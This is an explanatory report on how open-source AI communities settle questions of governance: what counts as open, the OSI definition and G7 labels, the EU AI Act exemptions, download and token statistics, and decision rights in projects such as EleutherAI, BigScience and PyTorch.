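# Open-source AI and open data communities as places where AI governance is worked out

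## What is shared in open AI, and who takes part

Open AI development means publishing AI systems, or the materials that went into them, so that people outside the organisation that made them can download, run, study and change them. (The company OpenAI keeps most of its models closed.) The practice grew out of open-source software, where programmers publish code under licences that let anyone reuse it, and it now extends to language models, image generators, robot controllers and the datasets behind them. Companies, universities, governments, foundations and unpaid enthusiasts all take part, and much of what they share goes through Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets for others to download. No single authority governs all of this, so the participants have had to work out among themselves what counts as open, who may change a shared project, which uses of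 a model are prohibited, whose writing may go into a dataset and when a model is too dangerous to publish.

### The parts of an AI system

The core of an AI model is its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Training software shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A developer can publish the resulting file of weights, the training code, the data, the code used to test the model, or the documents describing all of this, and can withhold the rest.

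A recipient who has the weights and a short program that specifies how to combine them can run the model on their own machine without paying the developer or sending it any data. They can also alter the model, but they cannot see how the weights were produced.

The training code shows how the developer cleaned the data, in what proportions it mixed the sources, and what it rewarded the model for. Another team can reuse the code to train a different model. Anyone who receives the training data can search it for private records or pirated books, and can check whether it contains the questions from a well-known test. If it does, a high score on that test means little. Someone who has both the code and the data can remove a suspect source and retrain the model to see what changes.

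Evaluation code is the least discussed of the parts. It contains the test questions, the exact wording of the prompts and the rule for marking answers. Small differences in these can change a score by several points, so a score published without the code is hard to compare with another model's. Documentation covers intended uses, known failures and the origin of the data. It can stand in for parts that the developer withholds, but readers have to take it on trust. *Charting a path forward for global collaboration in open source AI* (Osborne, 2025) summarises a closed forum of practitioners who thought documentation, training code and data were all crucial for reproducing a model and auditing its safety. They added that companies hesitate to adopt open models partly because the documents needed for due diligence are missing. Even with a complete release, most academic and volunteer groups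 lack the computing power to retrain a large model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer may withhold everything else. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.5 but not the text it trained the model on. Open-source AI requires developers to release more, though how much more is disputed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data and code, under licences that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. A dataset can also be open whether or not any model is. BigCode, a collaboration that builds models for writing software, published The Stack v2, a filtered collection of program code, for others to use and examine.

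In everyday speech, "open" now usually means open-weight. This is true of most of the models called open in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. The share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

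### Release is permanent, and anyone can alter a copy

A company that serves a model only from its own computers can switch it off. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when a US export-control directive covering its model Claude Fable 5 took effect three days after launch. Access resumed on 1 July, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Such an order could not have withdrawn an open-weight model from people who already had it. The developer can delete its own copy and a hosting platform can take down the page, but copies on other people's disks keep working because they don't need a connection to the developer. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies people already have. Copies of a published dataset can't be recalled or replaced either.

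Advocates of openness do not deny any of this. Krikorian (2026) is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, he grants that nobody can "unrelease" a model. But he argues that the off switch is part of the service contract, so it only affects a company's own customers, while anyone with bad intentions can use one of the millions of models already in circulation. This argument is strong if a comparable model is already available, but weak if the new one is much more capable. Some businesses also want models that cannot be withdrawn. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, reports that Mozilla points to the businesses that had built on Fable 5 and had no recourse while it was offline.

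Alteration usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. It takes far less computation than the original training because it starts from weights that already work. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, reduces the computation further. Suppose a table of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The method leaves W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), whose product has the same shape as W. The altered model then computes with W + BA. Together B and A hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original, and their maker can share them as a small separate file called an adapter. Other people quantise a model by rounding each weight from, say, 16 bits to 4. This leaves the model's behaviour mostly intact, cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size and lets many models run on a laptop.

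This freedom reduces the original developer's control over how the model is used. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the same weights that hold everything else, so further training can weaken or remove the refusals. A user can also repurpose a model without further training. In Krikorian's example, one developer builds a scam-call operation and another builds a nurse-advice line from the same model, and only the surrounding software differs.

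Each altered model is a derivative, and derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, or over 200,000 if every model tagged with the name is included. Outsiders cannot always tell which model a derivative was built on. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere, the US company that makes the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built it on Kimi.

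### The size of the field and the share of use

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies use it. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), gave these figures in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the September announcement that the chip maker had agreed to buy the platform. At the end of 2025, Hugging Face itself counted 13 million users and just over 2 million public models.

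Most of those models are little used, and about half have fewer than 200 downloads. Hugging Face also states that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) repeats this. The claim appears to be a misreading, because Longpre and colleagues give the same 49.6% for a larger group, the 2,875 models they collected by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. That group would be about 0.15% of the models then on the platform, so downloads would still be extremely concentrated.

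Downloads are only a rough measure of how much a model is used, because automated software repeatedly downloads some old models. For example, the tests for vLLM, a program for running models, download a small model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted one download per user per day and, for much of their analysis, ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

Another way to measure use is to count tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that suppliers charge for. Vercel, a US company, runs a gateway that passes software developers' requests to models from many suppliers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* gives the gateway's figures for July, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives those for August. The September figures come from a weaker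 source, Banyan Hill's *AI's 80% Reversal*, an investment newsletter.

| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | Vercel |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | Vercel |
| August | 56% | 14% | Kitson |
| September | over 71% | about 23% | Banyan Hill |

On OpenRouter, a similar service, 60% of the tokens requested from the United States in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren (2026) cites this figure from a November congressional report, along with the report's warning that such data could greatly understate the total because gateways don't record the use of models that companies run on their own machines. Vercel's volume figures are also too low, because they count only four laboratories that serve their own open-weight models.

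Gateway data also omit people who chat with a closed model in its maker's own app, which skews the picture in the opposite direction. Chinese laboratories' models produced about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2026, yet US models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). That comparison sorts models by country, not by openness, but it gives an idea of how unusual a gateway's customers are. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure, partly because it favours models that are hard to reach elsewhere.

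Token counts also differ from request counts because a coding agent can use a great many tokens on one task, and open-weight models do a disproportionate share of that work. By number of requests on OpenRouter, the US makers of closed models still led in mid-2026, Shrivastava reports. Mozilla's popular summary, that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but capture only 4% of revenue, combines figures from different periods. The third dates from late 2025, while the 4% dates from May to September of that year, when open models handled about a fifth of activity. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that by autumn 2026 open-weight models accounted for most of the tokens and a minority of the spending on gateways that developers use. Nobody has a reliable figure for their share of all AI use.

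### Who takes part

The companies that train large models contribute the most expensive part of open AI, and they give it away for commercial reasons. According to Shrivastava, Mozilla's analysts think Chinese firms gain programmers around the world who depend on their models, and that US limits on chip exports have less effect because users supply the hardware to run them. UA.News cites Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, who thinks open models may draw work to their makers' cloud services but sees lasting revenue as uncertain. Uren reports that Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, which are among the businesses adopting the models, told congressional investigators they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

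Chip and cloud firms contribute computing power and, increasingly, their own models. Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face. Huang presents this as a way to broaden access. Nvidia also gains customers as more people use open models, because developers optimise most of them for its processors. Amazon, which rents out computing power, released its first open-weight model in late 2026.

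Academic researchers supply methods, tests and criticism, and want results that others can reproduce. Volunteer groups such as EleutherAI and LAION began with similar aims and have published weights, code and datasets in full. Most unpaid contributors belong to no group. They adapt other people's models to a language, an artistic style or a home computer. Such unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's fell from around 70% to 37%, according to Hugging Face. Among models less than a year old, lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers, had the most downloads of any publisher in the year to August 2025. Its share was 16.4%, ahead of Google and DeepSeek, according to Longpre and colleagues.

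Foundations let competitors work on the same code without any one company owning it, and the foundations want their own standards and licences to spread. Osborne, who reports that practitioners praise this neutrality, works for the Linux Foundation. Governments and public institutes provide money and computing hardware. India subsidises access to some 38,000 processors, and South Korea has named five companies as national champions to build competitive domestic models. Both countries want to depend less on foreign suppliers, and open weights let a public body adapt a model to local data on hardware subject to its own country's laws.

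Data holders also take part. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of the world's source code, let BigCode train its StarCoder2 model on the archive, and BigCode followed the archive's ethical principles for such training. Many others, including writers, artists and website owners, became data holders without negotiating when developers collected their pages from the web.

### Governance without a central authority

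None of these parties can give the others orders, so governance here means the other ways they regulate one another's conduct. Definitions are one way. If a government exempts "open-source" systems from a duty, or a funder funds only those systems, whoever defines the term decides who benefits. Projects also have procedures for deciding whose changes enter the shared code and who can overrule whom. Licences attach conditions to a file, and Osborne's forum recommended a different set for models, software and datasets because they raise different legal questions.

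Technical defaults attract less notice and may shape more behaviour. Older formats for storing model weights could hide a program that ran as soon as someone opened the file. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers, and once the common tools had adopted it, most users became safer without deciding anything. Uren notes that DoorDash accepts only secure file formats and checks each model file against a digital fingerprint. Defaults can also carry a developer's choices to people who never examined them. The Open Source Initiative warns that when data and code stay private, decisions made upstream become the defaults of everyone downstream. Shared tests work through comparison, because a developer whose model scores badly on a benchmark that customers consult has a reason to fix the model.

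A participant who dislikes a rule can usually copy the code or weights and continue alone. Participants therefore follow rules most reliably when leaving would mean losing something, such as the use of a trusted name, a place on the main hosting platform or the help of other contributors.

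## Defining open-source AI

The meaning of "open source" software has been fairly stable for over 25 years. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit, maintains a checklist for licences called the Open Source Definition, which most of the industry accepts. One clause requires developers to supply source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". For ordinary software, that means the text programmers write rather than the file the computer runs. But nobody writes an AI model's weights by hand, and the clause doesn't specify whether a model's "source" is the weights, the training code, the training data or all three.

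### Drafting the definition

In 2022 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began consulting on how to define open-source AI. Early the next year it proposed a slow process that would end in 2025. By OSI's own account, its partners objected that companies were already misusing the term and that EU regulators might define it without them. The board then set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the definition to have support from people who build, deploy and use AI and from people affected by AI decisions, and it wanted examples of existing systems that qualified, which ruled out any definition too strict for an existing system to meet.

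More than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries took part, led by a firm that specialises in participatory design. At workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa, participants adapted four freedoms from the free software movement, which was a relatively easy part of the work. These let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes.

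The harder question was which components people need to exercise those freedoms. In February 2024, 32 volunteers formed four working groups, each studying one system: Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia, the multilingual model BLOOM and the image-processing library OpenCV. The volunteers included employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, a French government official, academics and a member of Ghana's health service. They voted on each component in a list the Linux Foundation had drawn up.

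The Open Source Initiative's *How was Open Source AI defined?* describes how components were classified by comparing their votes with μ, the average number of votes per component. A component with more than 2μ votes was "required", one with 1.5μ to 2μ was "likely required", one with μ to 1.5μ was "maybe required", and one with fewer than μ was "likely not required" or "not required". This rule ranks components against each other rather than measuring how many people think each one is necessary. If every member had voted for every component, each would have received μ votes and none would have been "required".

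The code for training and running a model, its architecture and its weights were all rated as required, while training datasets were rated "maybe required". OSI set its cutoff just above datasets, leaving them out of the requirements, a choice it calls arbitrary. It then tested whether this cutoff would admit systems that clearly weren't open.

Volunteers tried the drafts on 13 systems whose makers described them as open, though most reviewers couldn't find enough documentation to finish. Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. OSI had hoped for roughly this result, because it wanted to exclude Llama and include Pythia, whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States. The exercise showed that the drafts sorted familiar systems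 as intended, but it couldn't establish whether people can study a model properly without its data.

OSI published version 1.0 of its definition on 28 October 2024. Institutions that endorsed it at launch included the Mozilla Foundation, EleutherAI, Bloomberg and the software company SUSE. Meta, Google and Microsoft did not endorse it at launch, although their employees had taken part in the process. Some companies told OSI that the process had moved too fast for them to agree an official position. Other critics said that the selection of volunteers was biased and that voting was the wrong method. In *OSI AI*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) argued that the public quarrel over training data had already disproved any claim to consensus.

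### Information about the data instead of the data

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must describe all the training data, including anything they cannot share, and explain how they obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the data that is publicly available or that others can buy, and say where to get it.

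The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data into open, public, obtainable and unshareable, and states that developers must share open data, but the definition itself does not require this. A company that owns a dataset and could lawfully publish it can comply by describing it without publishing it.

The Open Source Initiative's case for accepting descriptions of training data in place of the data itself is mainly legal. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, and its policy analyst Jordan Maris set it out in *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to publication. EU copyright law sometimes lets developers train on protected works, but that permission doesn't cover redistributing them. Copyright law also differs between countries, so a dataset may be lawful in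 one and unlawful in another. Large collections nearly always contain some protected material by accident, so a model required to publish its data could lose its open-source status years after release.

OSI argues that if open-source developers could train only on data they could republish, they would be confined to a small niche while closed companies trained on everything else. It also argues that a good description of one hospital's dataset would let another hospital assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. OSI points out that people who modify a finished model, for example by fine-tuning it, don't necessarily use the original data.

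Opponents think the definition concedes too much by not requiring open data. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, found it hard to imagine open AI without open data and saw "a city-wide loophole for the use of proprietary data" in a late draft. A year after the launch, FOSS Force (2025) found that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock of the advocacy group OpenUK were still unconvinced. It reported that the community's main complaints included the missing data requirement, doubts that "open source" can apply to AI at all, and fears that stretching the term would make it useless.

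The objection is strongest on the freedom to study, because someone who has only a description of the training data can't search the data itself. OSI accepts that open data is the best way to let people study a system. Verifying that a description is good enough is also hard, since somebody would have to gather similar data, pay for a training run and decide what counts as "substantially equivalent".

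OSI's argument is persuasive for medicine, where the alternative may be no open-source models at all, but much less so for a company that withholds ordinary web text to protect a commercial advantage. Version 1.0 treats both cases the same way because it doesn't require developers to prove that they can't share their data.

### Revisions and the G7 labels

OSI planned to have a committee consider changes to the definition every quarter, but its website still offered version 1.0 on 1 December 2026 (Open Source Initiative, *ATO 2026*, 2026). OSI appointed a new executive director, Duane O'Brien, in April. By November it had begun a series of public discussions about the definition's future (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

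A more substantial change came from governments. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a non-binding set of labels for open AI, which OSI staff had spent three months helping to draft:

- **Weights Available AI** comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use.
- **Open Weights AI** provides the same files under an open-source licence.
- **Open Source AI** adds the training code and the training data. A description may replace data only where sharing is "legally or technically impossible".
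- **Open Source AI with Open Data** includes all the training data, without exceptions.

The third label is stricter than version 1.0, as the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges. A company that could share its data but chose not to would not qualify for the name. However, the ministers did not appoint anyone to decide when sharing is impossible.

### The Model Openness Framework

Maffulli rejects the idea that open source is a matter of degree. Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, use quite different licences, he argues, but both clear the same threshold. The Linux Foundation took the graded approach in its Model Openness Framework, which sorts 17 components into three cumulative classes:

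- **Class III, Open Model**, covers the architecture, final weights and basic documentation, including evaluation results and descriptions of the model and its data.
- **Class II, Open Tooling**, adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, together with the evaluation data.
- **Class I, Open Science**, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and copies of the weights saved during training.

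Each component must be released under a suitable open licence. OSI's threshold falls between two classes because it requires the data-preparation code from Class I but not the datasets.

The table applies the OSI definition, the framework and the G7 labels to five model families. OSI does not certify models, as Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* notes. The verdicts on OLMo and Llama 2 come from OSI's 2024 trial, and DeepSeek R1's class comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The remaining entries are judgements based on what each developer has released.

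| Model | Released | OSI definition | Framework class | G7 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Ai2) | Weights, code and training data | Passed in 2024 | I | Open Source AI with Open Data |
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | Weights, code and scripts for rebuilding the data | Probably passes | I if the scripts count as data, otherwise II | Open Source AI |
| DeepSeek R1 | Weights and an account of the training method | Fails | III | Open Weights AI |
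| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Weights and documentation | Fails | III at most | Open Weights AI |
| Llama (Meta) | Weights under Meta's own restrictive licence | Llama 2 failed in 2024 | None, because of the licence | Weights Available AI |

The OSI test gives DeepSeek R1 and Llama the same result, although R1's licence allows almost any use and Llama's does not. A business choosing between them would learn more from the grades. But Smith and colleagues argue that grading models on a spectrum helps companies defend whatever position they choose, because companies can justify any point on it with some respectable set of values.

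In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026), a co-founder of Mozilla, proposes that the EU make OSI's definition the minimum for public funding and offer more money and computing time to projects in higher classes of the framework. She would also reward projects that meet the standard of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which requires developers to make all their data available. This seems sensible, since a funder needs both a clear minimum and a way to reward projects that exceed it.

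### Exaggerated claims of openness

Critics call it "openwashing" when a company advertises a model as open but withholds what outsiders need to examine or rebuild it. OSI's trial gives some idea of how common this was in 2024. Of the 11 projects on which it published verdicts, four qualified, three needed only a change of licence, and four lacked required components.

In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse compared more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, documentation, licensing and means of access. Many systems that their makers called open source were open-weight at best. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concluded that many providers withheld information about training data to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny. That motive is harder to establish than the omissions themselves, because privacy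 and copyright concerns can also lead providers to withhold this information.

Even the narrower label "open-weight" can overstate how open a model is. Clubic cites a catalogue of 648 language models, dated 2 November 2026, which classes 310 as open-weight and 241 as closed. Several publishers gave no information about the licence, so users couldn't tell whether they were allowed to modify or redistribute what they had downloaded.

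### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The label also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relieves open-source developers of some duties, which gives companies a reason to claim the term. One exemption covers complete AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited by the Act, or subject to transparency duties such as telling people they are dealing with a machine.

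A separate exemption covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Baker notes that the developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. In return, the developer need not maintain technical documentation for the authorities or supply certain information to companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there.

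The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly in its 2025 guidelines. A licence that permits only research, excludes commercial use or limits the number of users doesn't qualify, and neither does a model whose developer charges for access. Llama's licence requires very large companies to seek separate permission from Meta, so it wouldn't qualify. Developers who do qualify must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

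None of these conditions requires a developer to release training data or training code. DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss can therefore count as open source under the Act while failing OSI's definition. OSI's partners had worried that the EU would define the term first, and to some extent it did, since the Act became law a few months before OSI released version 1.0 of its definition. Baker wants an EU body, possibly the AI Office, to publish criteria and check that systems meet them when developers claim the exemptions.

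Models with "systemic risk" cannot use the general-purpose exemption. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models as well. A common estimate of the operations used is six times the number of weights used per token times the number of training tokens. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. DeepSeek R1's base model uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold.

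Developers of models above the threshold must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. According to the Act's preamble, these duties apply to open models for a practical reason: developers may find it harder to take the required measures after releasing the weights. Regulators therefore want to hear about such models before release.

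### What participants want from openness

The Act treats openness as grounds for lighter duties, and people who work on open AI disagree about whether it should. Smith and colleagues studied this at a two-day workshop for which 75 people registered: 41 from academia, 15 from civil society, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation. After a day of talks, groups of seven to nine imagined a world ten years ahead that they would like to live in, then proposed actions and research that might lead to it. The organisers did not ask them to reach a consensus.

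The groups broadly shared the hope that AI would spread prosperity, strengthen communities and give people control over their data, under democratic institutions and without damaging the environment. They saw openness as shared stewardship of data, models, software and computing infrastructure, which goes far beyond publishing model weights.

Participants disagreed once they had to propose actions. One proposal was a "safe harbor for open developers", while another would have made developers liable for foreseeable harms. Some participants objected to holding open models to higher ethical standards than closed ones, because the extra burden might discourage people from contributing. Participants also disagreed about whether to put effort into more releases or into training, support and small models suited to particular communities.

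The sharpest contradiction was within one group, which wrote that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" but also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities. The dispute over OSI's definition involves a similar conflict between the benefits of disclosure and the interests of the people the data describes.

These findings show the range of views better than they show how common each one is. Most participants worked in the United States, and more than half were academics. The researchers inferred the tensions largely by comparing written proposals, so some may reflect hurried notes rather than settled disagreements. Many of the paper's authors had also taken part in the workshop. One of the more practical proposals was for governments to make openness the norm for systems they pay for, with narrow exceptions where it could endanger vulnerable people.

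## Who makes decisions in open AI projects and platforms

The Open Source Initiative's definition, the G7 labels and the Model Openness Framework all concern the files a developer publishes. A model can get the top grade under all three even if nobody outside the company had any say in how it was built. People who want to influence a model, and not just inspect it afterwards, need decision rights, mainly the power to set a project's goals, accept changes to shared code or data, choose a licence and approve a release.

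On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request", but only the project's maintainers can add it to the official copy. Contributors who disagree with the maintainers usually threaten to copy the code and continue alone. This threat is weaker in a project that trains large models because contributors cannot take the computing power with them, so the people who supply it may have as much influence as those who review the code.

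### Four ways to divide the decisions

The table shows who held each decision right in four well-known cases.

| Arrangement | Goals | Changes | Licence | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer community (EleutherAI before 2023) | Members who start a project and find helpers | Project leads | Project leads | Project leads |
| Time-limited collaboration (BigScience) | Organisers and working groups | Working groups | Working group on legal and ethical questions | Organisers |
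| Foundation-hosted project (PyTorch) | Senior maintainers | Maintainers of each part of the code | Fixed in the project's charter | Maintainers |
| Private development, then release (OpenAI's gpt-oss) | Company | Company | Company | Company |

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only through its own servers. The group had few written rules. A member's proposed project went ahead when enough people joined and somebody found processors to run it on. Google gave the volunteers access to its chips, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent the hardware for their largest early model, GPT-NeoX-20B. The volunteers chose their projects but depended on donors to finish them. In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff and money from companies including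 Hugging Face and Stability AI. Volunteers still take part, and the institute can plan further ahead than the chat group could.

BigScience was a much larger, fixed-term project that ran for about a year from May 2021 and produced the multilingual model BLOOM. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organisations took part, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised time on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. The organisers split participants into about 30 working groups on subjects such as data, model design, evaluation and law.

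BigScience participants also wrote an ethical charter listing values they would follow in their work, including openness, inclusivity, responsibility and multilingualism. They accepted that these values could conflict and did not rank them. The charter guided the participants, while a separate licence placed conditions on BLOOM's users. Some design decisions depended on the computing grant rather than on either document. The model's designers had about a million processor-hours and a deadline, so they worked out the best model they could train within those limits. After the workshop ended, some participants moved on to BigCode, but BigScience left no permanent organisation to correct or replace BLOOM.

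PyTorch is a software toolkit that researchers and companies use to build and train models. Meta created it and transferred it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in September 2022. Maintainers look after individual parts of the code, a smaller group of core maintainers can overrule them, and a lead maintainer settles any remaining disputes. The hierarchy is fairly steep for a project known for openness, but contributors can look up who will decide.

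A company that develops a model privately does not need such procedures. OpenAI's staff chose the size, training data and licence of gpt-oss and published the finished model in August 2025. Outsiders can report faults and build derivatives, but OpenAI does not have to reply or include their improvements in a later version.

### What studies of projects have found

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. Volunteers ran some of the projects, and research institutes, start-ups or large technology companies ran the others. The researchers asked where outsiders joined in, what motivated them and who coordinated the work, from initial training through refinement to reuse after release.

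The researchers found that a small number of selected partners usually did the early work and that participation widened after release. This fits earlier research they cite, which observed that most developers build an open model with little outside help and then publish it. Participation also varied by type of work, which the researchers divide into models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community activity. They argue that outsiders' opportunities depend on the expertise a task requires, how easily it divides into parts and who controls it. For example, a volunteer can write a test question in an afternoon but cannot contribute a small piece of a training run.

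Governance ranged from central control by a company to decentralised volunteer groups, and most projects had adopted some formal structure. The study had little more than one interviewee per project, so it shows this variety better than it shows how common each arrangement is. Interviewees who help to run a project may also describe it as more orderly than other contributors would. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face.

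Wide participation after a model's release also gives people less influence than it might seem. According to studies that Linåker and colleagues review, users gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. On Hugging Face, they tend to ask for documentation, help or access and seldom work on the model itself. Contributors to traditional open-source software stay longer, so they have time to earn a maintainer's trust. Members of Marin, a newer project, try to bring this pattern to model training. They work in public from the start and use pull requests and code review for the research itself.

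*From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) examines the written rules of three mature AI toolkits: PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow, and Paddle, from the Chinese company Baidu. It identifies 17 kinds of rule in 109 documents and traces their history through more than 1,700 recorded changes. All three projects had rules on everyday work, such as how to submit code and what standard it must meet. These generally appeared early and changed often. Rules on hierarchy, such as who can become a maintainer, differed considerably between projects, and many appeared later and then changed less.

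This suggests that contributors often learn how to submit work before they can read who has the authority to reject it. But managers had authority over the code before anyone wrote a public rule about it, because all three toolkits started inside large companies.

Noori, Zhang and colleagues looked at far more projects in less detail in *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects* (2025). They gathered governance files from 710 open-source repositories and, for 637 of them, paired the earliest usable version with the latest. They then used software to break each file into statements and identify who could act, what they could do and whether the rule used "must", "should" or "may".

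The researchers used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly a file covers different roles: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of statements about role i. H is 2 bits if four roles each account for a quarter of the statements, but only about 0.24 bits if one role accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each. Between the two versions, the average H for roles rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.87 bits. The average number of distinct roles rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and that of distinct actions from 3.86 to 4.46. Correcting for the greater length of later files removed more than half of each increase. The balance between "must" and "may" hardly changed.

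These figures do not show that founders gradually hand power to their communities. The study measured the text of the rules but not who won disputes, and a project can name several new committees while its founder keeps the final vote. Only 279 of the 637 pairs contained versions from different days. The files date from 2013 to 2022 and cover open-source software in general.

### What a neutral foundation can and cannot prevent

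When several competitors depend on the same software, each has reason to worry that the software's owner will change the terms. Redis, the company behind a widely used database of the same name, did this in March 2024 by moving to a more restrictive licence. Within about a week, Amazon, Google and others were backing a copy called Valkey at the Linux Foundation. They could copy the older code because it was still under an open licence, but they had to give up the Redis name.

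A foundation reduces this risk by holding the trademark and writing the licence into a charter. The PyTorch Foundation also separates funding from technical decisions. Companies pay for membership, and each company in the most expensive tier can appoint someone to a governing board that controls the budget, events and use of the trademark. Companies in cheaper tiers have less representation. Maintainers control the code and hold their positions as individuals, so no company has a reserved technical seat, and an engineer who moves from Meta to another employer can remain a maintainer.

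These rules stop a company from buying a vote on the code through its membership fee, but it can still gain influence by employing the people who do the work. A chip maker that pays a large team to test PyTorch on its processors will probably get better support than a rival that pays nobody, and the charter does not forbid this. A foundation also cannot make companies keep funding work that only small users need.

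The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, divides authority in a similar way. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. Each project keeps control of its own technical direction, while the governing board sets the budget and decides which new projects to admit. The power to admit projects could be important if two rival standards apply, because the board can give one the foundation's name and support.

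The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies, is looser. Its members work together on shared tools and argue publicly for open AI. The alliance cannot tell them what to release, and a company that joins takes on fewer constraints than one that gives away a trademark.

Critics doubt that such arrangements do much to limit large firms. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that companies can use openness to strengthen their position. When outsiders learn a company's tools, fix faults in them and build compatible products, the company gains trained workers and a market that suits its other services. Meanwhile, a few companies still control the computing power needed to train large models.

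Some executives and engineers have described their aims in much the same way. Linåker and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying of the Llama models, "I just want everyone to be using it", because wider use would make Llama better. They also quote a leaked memo in which Google engineers recommended "letting open source work for us". Linåker and colleagues caution that such remarks are anecdotal evidence about motives.

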